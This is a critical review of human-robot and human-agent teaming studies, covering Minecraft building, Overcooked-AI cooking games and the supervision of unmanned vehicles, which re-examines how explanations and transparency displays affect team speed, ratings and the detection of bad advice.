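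The paper also reports no significant difference between the tree and the phrase, so we can't conclude that only the tree supports projection, even though only the tree did better than no explanation. The phrase could have helped slightly less than the tree, with a difference too small to detect.

Paleja and colleagues labelled the conditions of the building experiment by the awareness each explanation was supposed to produce: perception only, perception and comprehension, or all three levels. But they did not measure the builders' awareness, and a builder absorbed in placing planks may hardly have looked at the tree.

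### Four houses per person

The 30 builders were between 18 and 23 years old and had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each began with a tutorial, and anyone who needed more than ten minutes had to leave the study. They then built the whole house alone while the robot stood still, which taught them the design and gave the researchers a measure of each person's speed. Most hardly needed the written plan afterwards.

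After that, each person built the house three more times with the robot, once in each condition, in random order. Before each build, they watched a half-minute video about the display. For the phrase and the tree, they also read a short tutorial, and the tree tutorial included a check that they could read the tree. The researchers told them they would work with three different robots, although all three ran the same program.

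The second comparison was between two groups of 15. One group received explanations of only the robot's choice of job, while the other was also told the robot's guess about what the person was doing. The extra information might help a builder notice that the robot had guessed wrong, but it also gave them more to read.

People who had built quickly alone also finished sooner with the robot (F(1, 26) = 23.5, p < 0.001). Paleja and colleagues then looked at the solo times, found two clusters and named them "experts" (17 people) and "novices" (13 people). Explanations affected the two groups differently:

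- Novices' times differed between the three conditions (F(2, 22) = 4.67, p < 0.05). They were faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the tree (p < 0.05 for each).
- Experts were slower with explanations than without (t(33) = 2.09, p < 0.05).
- Experts who also saw the robot's guess about them were slower than experts who saw only its choice of job (F(1, 15) = 5.27, p < 0.05). Novices showed no significant difference.

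The paper charts build times relative to the condition without explanations and doesn't state them in minutes, so readers can't tell from the tests whether experts lost ten seconds or two minutes. A display designer would most want to know how much time they lost.

The tree did not help novices even though it included the information in the phrase. The additional branches or the layout must have cancelled the benefit. The novices could probably read the tree, given the tutorial and its check. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (Paleja, 2023) describes a survey in which 34 people worked out by hand what a driving program would do. They were more accurate (p < 0.05) and faster (p < 0.001) with a decision tree than with a neural network, and they did not differ significantly between the tree and a written version of the same rules. A neural network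 is very hard to work through by hand, so the comparison strongly favors the tree. Still, people can follow a small tree when they are not also building a house, so the novices' problem was more likely a lack of time or attention.

### Who counted as an expert

"Novice" here means a slower builder, a misleading label for someone with 20 hours of practice who has just passed a tutorial and built the whole house alone. The experts were quick at Minecraft but had never worked with this robot. The experiment doesn't cover the different kind of expertise an operator gains from months with one machine.

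The solo builds came before any explanation, so a person's reaction to the explanations could not affect which group they were in. But the researchers decided to split the sample only after seeing how strongly solo speed predicted team speed. The paper doesn't state the cutoff between the groups or how the researchers chose it. It also doesn't report whether explanations changed build times across all 30 people. If the explanations helped slower builders and hindered faster ones by similar amounts, the overall effect would be close to zero.

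A more informative analysis would keep each person's solo time as a number and test whether the benefit of an explanation shrinks steadily as solo speed increases. It would use all 30 people at once and avoid treating builders just either side of the cutoff as different kinds of builder.

The paper reports no direct test of whether the explanations affected novices and experts differently, which a claim of a group difference normally requires. This is less of a problem than usual because the two effects point in opposite directions. If an explanation significantly speeds up one group and significantly slows down another, the difference between the groups will generally be significant too. But the novices' gain was for the status phrase alone, while the experts' loss appears to combine the phrase and the tree, so the experts may have lost time only with the tree.

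The expert result is also fragile. A t of 2.09 with 33 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.044 (calculated here). Testing two groups calls for a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.025. The novices' overall result meets it, with a p-value of about 0.020, but the experts' result does not. The comparison of experts with and without the robot's guess also misses it, with a p-value of about 0.037.

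The paper also doesn't give enough detail to tell which analysis produced the 33 degrees of freedom. One possibility is an analysis of all 51 expert builds that allows for differences between people, which would be sound. Another is a test of 34 differences, two per expert, in which each explained build is compared with the same unexplained one. Each expert's two differences are not independent, because they share a baseline. If the researchers treated them as independent, the corrected p-value would be roughly 0.1 (calculated here, assuming a correlation of 0.5).

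Practice could also have distorted the results. Everyone built the same house four times, and most people presumably got faster. Random ordering spreads this advantage evenly on average, but 13 novices can't be divided equally among the six possible orders. If several novices happened to build without an explanation first, the phrase would look better than it was. Among the experts, a similar chance imbalance could make explanations look harmful. The researchers could check this by adding the order of the builds to their analysis.

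The comparison between experts who saw the robot's guess and experts who did not has a different weakness, because the two groups were made up of different people. If the 17 experts split about evenly, each group had eight or nine, and one or two unusually slow builders could produce much of the gap.

None of this makes the opposite conclusion more likely. The novices' gain from the status phrase is reasonably well supported for such a small group, although significant effects in small studies tend to be overestimates. The experts' loss is plausible but should be tested again with the groups defined in advance. The later experiment by Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024), reported in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, used the cooking game Overcooked-AI, so it doesn't repeat this one.

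### Does reading cost more than it saves?

Paleja and colleagues suggest that paying attention to the explanation hinders an expert more than the knowledge helps, and they take the slower times of experts who saw more information as support. The robot was cooperative and perhaps did roughly what an experienced player would expect anyway, so the display took time without adding much.

The same display could help one player and slow another. Suppose a player glances at the tree 60 times for two seconds each, for a total of 120 seconds, and knowing the robot's plans saves eight unnecessary trips for materials. A slow player who needs 20 seconds per trip would save 160 seconds, for a net gain of 40 seconds. A fast player who needs only 10 seconds per trip would save 80 seconds and lose 40 seconds overall.

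In this example, both players learn the same amount from the tree. The fast player loses time only because mistakes delay a fast player less. So the experts' result, if it is real, could occur even if they didn't already know what the robot would do.

The example also shows why separate results for each format would be useful. If a glance at the status phrase takes half a second, 60 glances take 30 seconds. If the phrase saves the same eight trips, the slow player saves a net 130 seconds and the fast one 50. Experts might then save time with a short phrase but lose time with a tree, and a comparison that combined the formats would not show this.

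The paper's abstract describes the novices as "susceptible to cognitive overhead". This is an inference from their build times, because nobody tracked where the builders looked or how long they spent reading.

The experiment included one direct measure of effort, the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire that participants filled in after each build. The paper's supplement reports no significant difference in workload between the three conditions, or between people who did and did not see the robot's guess.

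This result, from the measure best suited to testing the overhead explanation, neither supports nor refutes it. With 30 people, a paired comparison would often miss a difference smaller than about half the spread of the per-person differences (calculated here). The questionnaire's items also agreed with each other less than those of any other scale in the study. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this agreement, was 0.68, while the other scales ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 and the usual minimum is 0.7. Lower frustration might also have offset higher mental demand, leaving the total almost unchanged.

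Workload ratings are better at detecting overload than small delays, because a distraction can slow people down without feeling like hard work. A builder who looks at the bottom of the screen every few seconds loses time, but may remember the build as no more tiring than the others.

Besides reading the explanation, experts may have spent time trying to steer the robot. A player who has just learned that the robot reacts to what they do may, for instance, craft something so that it will fetch wood. Paleja and colleagues note that participants were free to provoke the robot to understand it better. Such experiments take time, and players are more likely to try them when the tree shows the exact conditions the robot reacts to. Showing the robot's guess about the person would lead to even more experiments.

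A fourth condition, with a panel of changing but irrelevant text, could separate these possibilities. If experts were just as slow in that condition, the delay would come from having something to look at. If only real explanations slowed them, it would come from what they did with the information.

### The expertise reversal effect

In educational psychology, the expertise reversal effect occurs when teaching methods that work very well with inexperienced learners lose their benefit, or even do harm, with more experienced ones. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues reviewed such methods in *The expertise reversal effect* (2003). Slava Kalyuga, a co-author of that review, attributes the effect to working memory, the small amount of information a person can handle at one time. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2009), he argues that methods that help beginners can make more knowledgeable learners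 do additional mental work, which uses up part of this capacity.

A beginner can follow a worked solution to an algebra problem instead of searching for the steps. Someone who already has a method learns nothing new from the solution but still has to read it, compare it with that method and work out whether the differences matter.

The effect is well documented in teaching. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support (d = 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with little support (d = −0.428). Both effects are close to medium.

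"Expertise" usually has a more limited meaning in this research than in everyday speech. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* defines it as narrow, task-specific knowledge, and typically as a person's position relative to other learners. That definition makes it more reasonable to divide 30 Minecraft players into experts and novices by how fast they build.

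The 2021 paper doesn't cite the teaching research, but its pattern of results looks similar. That research makes the expert result more believable than it would be from 17 people alone. However, the two situations differ, which limits how much the teaching research can support the result.

In teaching studies, experienced learners already know much of what the extra support contains. The Minecraft experts knew the game, but the explanations were about a robot that was new to everyone. The parallel holds only if knowing the game also let them guess what the robot would do. It may have, since a sensible helper fetches whatever the house needs next. The researchers could have checked by asking builders to predict the robot's actions before they saw any explanation, then comparing the predictions of fast and slow players.

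Teaching studies also measure what people have learned, often by testing them after the help is removed, whereas build time was measured while the help was still on the screen. A tree that slows an expert down on the first house might teach them enough to build the fifth faster without looking at it. Each person built only one house with each explanation, so this benefit had little time to appear.

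The novices' results fit the theory only in part. Slower builders gained from the status phrase, as one would expect of people who need support, but not from the tree, which contained more information. This is probably because the phrase gives the robot's current action directly, whereas builders have to interpret the tree's branches to learn anything more from it.

Differences in motivation could also explain the teaching results. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* mentions that support can make beginners feel more competent but experienced learners feel less autonomous. This explanation seems to fit the builders poorly, since the display described the robot and gave them no instructions.

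A robot with unexpected habits would help test why experts slowed down. Suppose it collected stone first when any experienced player would start with wood. If experts lost time because the explanations repeated what they could already guess, they should now benefit from them. If the main problem was having to look at the display, the explanations might still slow them down, unless the robot's surprises would otherwise delay them more. The original experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities because the pilot study had tuned the robot to be cooperative.

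Designers can also have people read explanations when nobody is building. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, present a tool that lets people review a Minecraft session and analyse what happened. A builder who studies the robot between sessions uses spare time instead of building time, but then has to remember what they learned. A status phrase would still be the easier way to find out what the robot is currently doing.

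### Slower builders with a better opinion of the robot

After each build, participants also rated the robot and the team. Paleja and colleagues found that novices and experts gave similar ratings, and reported them together. We calculated the p-values in the table from the published test statistics.

| Rating | Participants | Higher than with no explanation | Overall p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the robot | All 30 | Tree and phrase | 0.002 |
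| Perceived intelligence | All 30 | Tree | 0.018 |
| Working alliance | All 30 | Tree | 0.022 |
| Positive teammate traits | All 30 | Tree | 0.050 |
| Improvement | 15 who saw only the robot's choice of job | Tree | 0.013 |
| Trust | The same 15 | Tree | 0.042 |

Ratings of the team's fluency and of the robot's contribution and likability did not differ significantly. A Bonferroni correction for all ten scales, including workload, would lower the significance threshold to 0.005, and only closeness would remain significant.

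Paleja and colleagues write in their discussion that all users found the robot with the tree more trustworthy, but their analysis shows this only for the 15 people whose display left out the robot's guess about them. The same applies to ratings of improvement, which they interpret as seeing the robot as more capable of learning. The robot followed the same fixed rules in every condition, so participants who thought that one version learned better were mistaken, even though its complete decision tree had just been on their screen.

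The ratings also don't match the build times. Novices worked faster with the phrase than with the tree, but only the tree raised ratings of intelligence and working alliance. Experts were slower with explanations, but their ratings were similar to the novices'. A developer who chose a display based on these questionnaires would probably pick the tree, even though it made neither group faster.

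## Working with learned teammates in a cooking game

The Minecraft robot followed rules researchers wrote by hand. To study people working with agents that have learned their policies, researchers often use Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it.

Two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns the team 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, use whatever is in front of them, or wait. In narrow kitchens, the players easily block each other. In others, the best plan is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

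Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and they kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. People learned such habits during the game and worked around them, and an explanation might save them some of that effort.

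### Seeing the agent's rules and editing them

In their 2024 study, Paleja and colleagues let some people read their teammate's policy and others rewrite it. They randomly assigned 50 people aged 18 to 32 to five groups of ten. Each person played four games in each of two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass items across it. In Optional Collaboration, each player can cook alone, but a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points instead of 30, so sharing ingredients is worthwhile.

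| Group | Agent's policy | What happened between games |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Decision tree | The person saw the tree and could change it |
| Retrain | Decision tree | The agent trained for five minutes with a model of the person's play, then the person saw the tree |
| See | Decision tree | The person saw the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden | The same tree as in the See group | The person saw nothing |
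| Network | Neural network | The person saw nothing |

Training produced trees with 256 end points, but a program then removed every branch that could never apply, leaving only two end points in the first kitchen and three in the second. Each end point holds probabilities for several actions, such as fetching an onion or putting something on the counter, so even someone who had memorized the tree could not always predict the next action. People in the Edit group could change the conditions, actions and probabilities, expand the tree to 16 end points, and take as long as they wanted.

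The See and Hidden groups played with the same agent, so comparing them isolates the effect of seeing the policy. Their scores did not differ significantly in either kitchen. But with ten people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d was about 1.3 or more (calculated here). The tree also had only three end points, so people could have worked out much of it just by playing. Reading during play may have slowed the expert builders in Minecraft, but it can't explain the lack of a benefit here, because the See group read the tree between games.

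Comparing the Edit and See groups isolates the effect of editing. In the last game, which participants knew was the one that counted, the Edit group scored significantly higher than the See group in Optional Collaboration but not in Forced Coordination. The paper's appendix lists no significant advantage for the Edit group over the Hidden group in that game. Of the five groups, only Edit and Retrain improved significantly from the first game to the fourth in Optional Collaboration (p < 0.01 for each). No group improved significantly in Forced Coordination.

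Editing changes the agent and also lets the person know exactly what has changed. The study can't show which of these raised the scores. The researchers could find out by pairing each edited agent with a second person who never sees the tree. If that person scored just as well, the scores rose because the agent was better. The Retrain group's improvement suggests this explanation, because its members changed nothing themselves.

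Some people could not make good use of the editor. Those who knew decision trees well improved more in Optional Collaboration (p < 0.01). Usability ratings for the interface varied widely, with a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 28.

The Network group did best overall. In Forced Coordination, its members' highest scores were significantly better than those of all four tree groups. In Optional Collaboration, they were significantly better than those of the See, Hidden and Retrain groups, but not the Edit group. The network was already the stronger player in simulations with the partners the agents had trained with, scoring 403 against the tree's 315 in the first kitchen and 295 against 171 in the second. The Hidden group couldn't see its agent's policy either, yet it scored significantly lower than the Network group, so the gap between those two groups must come from the agents' ability.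 The results therefore don't show that people work better with agents they can't read. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for better ways of training readable policies.

Participants' ratings of their agents mostly followed the scores. In Optional Collaboration, the Edit and Network groups both rated their agents more highly as teammates than the Retrain and Hidden groups did, and did not differ significantly from each other. In Forced Coordination, the ratings did not differ significantly between groups. Participants also completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after every game, but the paper doesn't report the results.

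### When to send a message

Fernandes and Sardinha gave people explanations during the game. In a pilot with eight graduate students, they first tried displaying the agent's current job continuously. The agent can change its job ten times a second, and it often does so even when its behaviour looks steady. The students couldn't understand the messages in time to react, and many of the changes made no difference to what the students should do. They reported concentrating on the game instead of the messages.

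In the final version, the program sends a message only when one of four rules applies. They are listed here in order of priority:

1. *Blocking*: the person is standing on the agent's target or close to its path. The agent might announce that it is moving around the person to fetch an onion.
2. *Critical path*: the agent has selected a job that the soup depends on, such as adding the last onion.
3. *Distance*: the agent has travelled a set number of tiles since the last message.
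4. *Change of job*: the agent has switched to something else.

The program waits at least six seconds between messages, which allows at most 14 messages in an 80-second game (calculated here). The wait also holds back corrections. If the agent announces that it will fetch an onion and drops the job a second later, the person may get no new message for another five seconds. A text message stays on the screen for four seconds, so it can still be showing when it is no longer true.

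The 38 participants each played four games in Counter Circuit, a kitchen with a long counter in the middle. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 read the messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard them read by a synthetic voice.

People without explanations scored 125.0 on average and people with them scored 114.2 (p = 0.136, d = −0.51). If each soup earned the standard 20 points, the difference is about half a soup per game. The text group averaged 112.9 and the speech group 116.0 (p = 0.745).

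Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the messages may have disrupted players who already coordinated well. Their participants were keen gamers who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10. But if the messages were distracting, speech should have lowered scores more than text, since several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until the later games. One, who had been watching the middle of the screen, saw them only in the last game. The speech group scored slightly higher than the text group, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

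Workload did not differ significantly either. On a seven-point scale, mental demand averaged 3.12 with text and 3.15 with speech, and effort averaged 3.71 and 3.23 (p = 0.351). These figures compare only text with speech, so they don't show whether having messages at all changed the workload.

### Faster improvement from a lower start

Scores rose by 11.2 points per game with spoken explanations, 8.0 with written ones and 4.6 with none. Fernandes and Sardinha think explanations may help people adapt to the agent, although the difference between people with and without explanations was not significant (p = 0.087).

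The groups' average scores suggest a less favourable reading. If the reported scores are averages over the four games, and scores changed in a straight line with these slopes, the people with explanations were about 18 points behind in the first game and 4 points behind in the fourth (calculated here). They improved faster mostly because they started lower and were catching up. The messages may have confused people at first, or the groups with explanations may have included weaker players by chance. People played no game before the explanations began, so it is impossible to tell which.

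The result also depends heavily on individual participants. The Fernandes and Sardinha extended abstract, published in May 2026, gives an average improvement of 5.4 points per game for the group without explanations and a p-value of 0.158. The full version, from August 2026, gives 4.6 points and a p-value of 0.087. The degrees of freedom show that the full version includes one more person in this analysis. If that person was in the group without explanations and their score fell by 6 points per game, that would account for the change in the average (calculated here).

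### What 38 people can show

A study's statistical power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups and a two-sided test at 0.05, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the target of 80%. The formula gives about 63 people per group for a medium effect (d = 0.5) and 392 for a small one (d = 0.2). Fernandes and Sardinha had 14 people without explanations and 24 with them, so their chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5 was only about 30% (all calculated here).

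They acknowledge this and call the work exploratory. Their analysis gives d = 0.86 as the smallest effect they had an 80% chance of detecting. They seem to have calculated that figure for a one-sided test. For the two-sided test they report, it is about 0.97 (calculated here).

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations on the score runs from about 25 points lower to 4 points higher (calculated here from the reported test). The data are compatible with a loss of more than a full soup per game, and also with no effect. A medium benefit would be about 11 points, which is outside the interval. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that these messages did not give these players a medium or large improvement in average score, but it doesn't show whether the messages lowered it.

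The difference in scores was in the same direction as in the 2021 Minecraft study, where explanations slowed down expert builders, but it was not significant, so it neither confirms nor refutes that finding. The 2021 study also grouped people by how fast they did the task itself, whereas Fernandes and Sardinha asked about general experience with games. Someone who plays video games every week may still be new to cooking with an agent. Their study also had very few inexperienced players to compare with the rest.

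### Why speech may have weakened the bond

After the last game, participants rated the agent on 13 scales. The conditions differed significantly on only one, which measured how strongly participants felt a bond with the agent as a working partner. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.65 without explanations, 4.26 with text and 3.23 with speech (p = 0.003, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0038). Ratings were significantly lower with speech than in the other two conditions, which did not differ significantly from each other. The gap between speech and no explanations is d = 1.7 (calculated here), probably an overestimate because only ten people heard the voice.

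Fernandes and Sardinha think people treat a spoken intention as a promise. When a human teammate calls out "I'll get the onion", others plan around it, but this agent can't make such a commitment. A participant in the text group noticed that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another, and began to watch what it did instead. People who heard the messages could hardly miss the mismatch. One of them had expected to become more synchronised with the agent but felt that it blocked them more with each game. By contrast, a participant wrote "I think we became friends" after playing with the silent agent.

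The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Fernandes and Sardinha don't report how often the agent dropped a job it had just announced, which would be a natural way to measure the fidelity of its status explanations. Participants may also have disliked the voice, which came from their own browsers and varied in quality, or been annoyed by the interruptions. Fernandes and Sardinha argue that the similar workload scores rule out intrusion as a cause, but comparing 14 people with ten could reliably detect only very large differences, and a voice can irritate people without making a task harder.

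Researchers could test this idea by using the same voice with an agent that always finishes the job it announces. People should feel closer to this agent if broken promises caused the problem, but not if the voice did.

The bond result also needs replicating because the extended abstract reported no significant differences on any of these questionnaires (all p > 0.05). Both versions describe the same 38 people, so the change presumably comes from how the researchers scored or grouped the questions.

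### Drawing the next three moves

The most favourable results come from a study that showed players where the agent was about to go. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate program to predict an agent's actions from recordings of its games with itself and with other agents. The program needs no access to the agent's policy. It uses the last ten steps of the current game to predict the agent's next three actions, then draws them in the kitchen as arrows and icons.

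The researchers divided 87 people into three groups. One group saw these predictions, one saw random predictions and one saw none. Each person played two games in each of five kitchens, one with each of two learned agents. One agent had trained only with itself, and the other had trained with a varied set of partners, which usually makes an agent more cooperative.

Accurate predictions raised scores significantly compared with no predictions in four of the five kitchens, after correction for multiple tests. Wang and colleagues also report overall tests that treat the 430 games per agent as independent, although each person contributed up to five of them. The tests for individual kitchens avoid this problem because each person played only one game per agent in each kitchen. With about 29 people per group, a difference needs an observed d of roughly 0.5 to be significant (calculated here),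 so the significant gains observed were at least medium-sized.

The random arrows served as a control, as a panel of irrelevant text would have done in the Minecraft study. They were as eye-catching as the real arrows, but Wang and colleagues found that they made no marked difference to scores. The benefit of the real arrows therefore came from what they showed. The result also suggests that a moving display doesn't necessarily slow people down, at least when it appears where they are already looking.

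The program correctly predicted between 60% and 87% of the agents' actions in games with people, depending on the agent and the kitchen. It was less accurate than in test games between agents for seven of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen (the paper reports eight). This is probably because an agent's next action depends on what its partner does, and people do things that the agents' training partners didn't.

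The arrows did not help more where the predictions were more accurate. In a kitchen called Matrix, which has several sensible ways to divide the work, the arrows raised scores even with the agent whose actions the program predicted correctly only 60% of the time. In Clear Division, the program was right 78% and 83% of the time for the two agents, but scores did not improve. Most teams there settled on an obvious arrangement in which one player filled the pots and the other served, so their paths hardly crossed and people had little need to predict the agent.

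Participants who saw the accurate predictions also rated themselves better able to predict the agent's intentions. Wang and colleagues call this situational awareness, but they did not test whether people could predict the agent. People might have felt able to do so just because three arrows on the screen showed its next moves. The agent was the same in all three groups, and participants who saw accurate predictions were no more satisfied with it than the others. People who saw random arrows were not told that the arrows were random, and tended to rate them 3 or 4 out of 7.

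### Explaining when the person seems to have a different plan

In the studies so far, the timing of an explanation depended on the agent or on where the players stood. In *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020) instead based the timing on what the person seemed to be trying to do. They built their own cooking game, in which a person and a robot make apple juice at separate workstations. The robot was a planner, not a learned agent.

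The robot works out the fastest way to divide the jobs. It also estimates the person's plan by comparing their movements with simulated movements towards different goals. If the robot's plan has the person fetching a plate but they walk towards the apples, the robot lowers its estimate of the probability that they are following its plan. If that estimate drops below a set threshold, the robot explains what both of them should be doing now and shows pictures of the kitchen before and after the action. If the person carries on, the robot makes a new plan around what they are doing.

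One group got explanations timed in this way, a second got them after 9.3 seconds without any action, and a control group got none. After the exclusions, the groups had ten, ten and seven people. Each team made two orders of juice.

For the first order, the overall difference in completion time was not significant (p = 0.152). Gao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations timed by the person's plan made teams faster than no explanations (p = 0.044). These p-values are inconsistent, because given the overall result, any two-sided comparison between two of the groups would have a p-value of at least about 0.055, even without a correction for multiple comparisons (calculated here). The second order showed no significant effect (p = 0.658), which Gao and colleagues attribute to practice.

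Another hint that the explanations helped beginners is that two people in the control group got completely lost and never finished. Gao and colleagues excluded them, which made the control group look better than it otherwise would have. Still, the difference between two failures out of nine without explanations and none out of 20 with them could be chance (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test, calculated here).

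Ratings of the robot's helpfulness (p = 0.019) and efficiency (p = 0.029) differed between groups and were highest when the explanations followed the person's apparent plan. But these explanations also told people what to do next, so a person could follow them and finish sooner without being any better at predicting the robot.

*Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (2026) develops a similar idea by aiming help at gaps in the user's knowledge. Its 20 participants used a single-player version of Overcooked-AI, so they had no teammate to predict.

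### Content, timing and commitment

| Study | What the explanation covered | When people saw or heard it | Did the agent keep to it? | Effect on the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2020 | Both players' current goals and actions | When the person seemed to have another plan | Yes, until it made a new plan | Unclear for the first order, none found for the second |
| Paleja and colleagues, 2024 | The agent's whole policy | Between games | Yes, but the policy chose partly at random | None found from seeing it, some gain from editing it |
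| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | The agent's next three moves | Throughout the game | 60% to 87% of predicted moves were correct | Higher scores in four of five kitchens |
| Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026 | The agent's current job | At most every six seconds | It could switch at the next step | No significant difference |

The arrows covered the shortest period. Wang and colleagues ran the game at five steps a second, so three moves take 0.6 seconds (calculated here), which is enough to show which way the agent is going around a counter. The program can redraw the arrows as the game moves on, so a wrong prediction soon disappears. In the 2026 study, by contrast, a person might rely on an outdated message for several seconds.

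This could explain why the arrows helped and the messages didn't, but the experiments differed in other ways too. Wang and colleagues had about twice as many people per group and ran the game at half the speed, which gave players more time to look and react. Their arrows appeared in the kitchen, while the text messages were at the bottom of the screen. Showing arrows continuously also worked, but showing phrases continuously overwhelmed people, probably because reading a phrase takes longer than glancing at an arrow.

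Only Gao and colleagues compared different timings of the same kind of explanation, and they found no significant difference in completion time (p = 0.120 for the first order). The best timing may also change as a team gains experience. Fernandes and Sardinha cite a 2023 study by Rui Zhang and others in which people liked a teammate that volunteered information but found too many messages distracting once the team had a routine.

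Some participants in the 2026 study wanted to know more than the agent's current job. One wanted to divide up the work, which would require the agent to stick to a role. Fernandes and Sardinha propose an agent that commits to its plan for longer. Its messages would be more reliable, but it would adapt more slowly. For example, it might get in the way by bringing another onion, as its message said it would, after the person has already filled the pot.

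## Supervising several vehicles or robots, and the cost in attention

Someone who directs several unmanned vehicles has more to keep track of than someone paired with a single agent in the cooking games. Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five early studies of this kind of work in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, written for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. She warns that operators of several vehicles may lose situational awareness, rely too heavily on the automation or let their skills decline.

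Researchers in this field study transparency, meaning how much an operator can see of what an automated system is doing and why. Many use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. It has three levels of transparency, to match the three levels of situational awareness. The first level of transparency covers the agent's current goals and actions, the second its reasons, and the third what it expects to happen and how sure it is.

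In the vehicle experiments below, a planning program recommends which vehicle to send, and the operator accepts or rejects the recommendation. Operators don't have to predict what the vehicles will do. The experiments therefore test whether an explanation helps people find faults in one program's advice, which is useful evidence about oversight but only indirect evidence about predicting a team.

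### Three amounts of detail about a plan

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants sent a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a planning agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. The first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. Every participant did eight missions at each of three levels of detail.

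Bhaskara reports how often people accepted the first choice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The figures for the lowest level are calculated here from the gains she gives.

| What the operator saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The plans only | 76% | 55% |
| The plans and the reasons, such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities | 87% | 67% |
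| The plans, the reasons and what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect speed | 89% | 81% |

Someone who accepted every first choice would be right in 62.5% of missions. Participants were right in about 68% when they saw only the plans, 80% when they also saw the reasons, and 86% when they saw the uncertainty as well (all figures calculated here).

The lowest level is only a display, while the other two explain the recommendation. Reasons probably helped because operators could compare them with what they had read in their messages. If the agent preferred a vehicle for its speed but the commander cared more about something else, operators could see the conflict from the list of reasons.

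The uncertainty information helped people most with rejecting wrong advice, raising the rejection rate by a significant 14 percentage points. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice, so they must have become better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than more suspicious of all advice.

People also trusted the agent's decisions more with the full information than with the plans alone. Reasons without uncertainty did not differ significantly from either. (Bhaskara's closing summary describes this as a gain over reasons alone, which contradicts her detailed account.)

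Response times did not increase with the level of detail, and neither did workload, which Mercado and colleagues measured both subjectively and objectively. They contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance but also increased workload and response times.

### When more detail didn't help

The other studies in Bhaskara's review had more mixed results. In one by Julia Wright and others (2016), participants guided a convoy, and an agent sometimes recommended changing its route. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than when it gave none. When it also said how old that information was, they accepted significantly more wrong recommendations than with the reason alone, and not significantly fewer than with no reason.

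Bhaskara interprets this as complacency caused by too much information. But the addition was only a few words long, so overload is an unlikely explanation. Wright and her co-authors noted that the addition seemed to create ambiguity. A person who reads that a fog report is an hour old has to guess, without help from the display, whether the fog is still there.

Only one of the five studies measured situational awareness. Anthony Selkowitz and others (2016) had people watch a simulated robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers, and paused the simulation to ask them about it. Perception scores did not differ between the display's four levels of detail. Projection scores were significantly higher when the display included predicted outcomes than when it showed only the robot's status, or only its status and reasons.

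This is an easy prediction test, because the questions were about outcomes and the display showed predicted outcomes. A fourth version added uncertainty, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of any other version. The data don't establish Bhaskara's conclusion that uncertainty undid the benefit, because the fourth version may still be about as good as the highest-scoring one.

### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

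A larger and more recent experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), shows more clearly what people do with an explanation. The 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each, they chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The importance of these three factors changed from mission to mission, and rain or other conditions could alter their values. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other vehicle.

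In half of the missions, the program displayed only how it weighted the three qualities. In the other half, it also displayed which vehicle it rated better on each quality, the scores it had calculated and the conditions it had included. An attentive reader could catch its mistakes, because a condition it had left out was missing from the graph, and one it had miscalculated had the wrong number beside it. In 10% of the missions with correct advice, the graph contained a harmless mistake, so people couldn't succeed by rejecting the advice whenever they saw an error.

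With the fuller display, people accepted significantly more of the correct advice (d = 0.70 for those who were not shown the program's confidence), made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice (F < 1), even though the screen now showed the evidence that it was wrong.

The fuller display therefore made people more inclined to agree. They became better overall at distinguishing right from wrong advice, but almost all of the improvement came from accepting good recommendations. This is disappointing for an operator whose main job is to stop the occasional bad plan.

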